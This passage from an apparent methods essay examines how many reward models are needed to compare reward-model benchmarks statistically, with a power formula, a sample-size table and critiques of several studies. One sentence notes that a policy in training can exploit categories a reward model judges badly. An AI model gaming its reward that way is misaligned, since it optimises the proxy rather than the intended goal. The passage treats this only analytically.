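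Their suggestion about weak spots needs more caution. They tried giving more weight to a reward model's worst categories instead of averaging its accuracy over all of them, and the correlation peaked at 0.80. This makes sense because a policy in training can exploit any category that the reward model judges badly. With only nine reward models, however, the increase from 0.77 to 0.80 is about a fifth of a standard error, and they chose the best setting after seeing the results. Among the statistics that Wen and colleagues tried on five responses per prompt, the ξ correlation, a recent measure, scored highest for best-of-N, at 0.677. Its lead over plain accuracy was smaller than its variation between draws.

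Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the design on one group of reward models and reporting its correlation on another. But with nine or 14 reward models, neither group would be large enough to be useful.

### How many reward models a comparison takes

Estimating a single correlation near 0.8 to within about 0.1 takes roughly 50 reward models. Comparing two test designs can take fewer models or many more, depending on how similar the designs' scores are. If both designs score the same reward models, part of the error cancels, as it does when two reward models score the same pairs.

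Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two designs' correlations with the results, $z_1$ and $z_2$ their Fisher transforms, and $r_{12}$ the correlation between the two sets of test scores. A formula that Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin published in 1992 then gives the number of reward models for 80% power:

$$n=3+\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2(1-r_{12})\,h}{(z_1-z_2)^2},\qquad h=\frac{1-f\,\overline{r^2}}{1-\overline{r^2}},\qquad f=\frac{1-r_{12}}{2(1-\overline{r^2})}$$

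Here $\overline{r^2}$ is the average of $r_1^2$ and $r_2^2$, and $f$ may not exceed 1.

| True correlations with the results | Tests correlate at 0.7 | Tests correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 170 | 70 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 580 | 230 |

Scores on established tests often correlate even more closely than that. Across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench correlate at 0.97, although the three spoiled models raise that figure.

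This formula supports only some of Kim and colleagues' findings. When the rejected solutions came from varied models, rewriting the human solutions raised r² from 0.25 to 0.82, which is significant even with 14 reward models. The difference between averaged scores (0.85) and strict scores (0.94) is not significant unless the two sets of scores correlate above about 0.95.

Studies of best-of-N sampling can include many reward models because each one can score the same stored responses, which is how Malik and colleagues got to 113. Reinforcement learning needs at least one training run per reward model, and more if the researchers want to separate the reward model's effect from luck. A well-funded laboratory could do 70 runs with a small policy, but the result would apply only to that policy and optimiser. The easiest way to reach 70 is to add versions of one reward model trained with different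 learning rates, but these would contribute little, since developers actually choose between reward models with different bases and different data.
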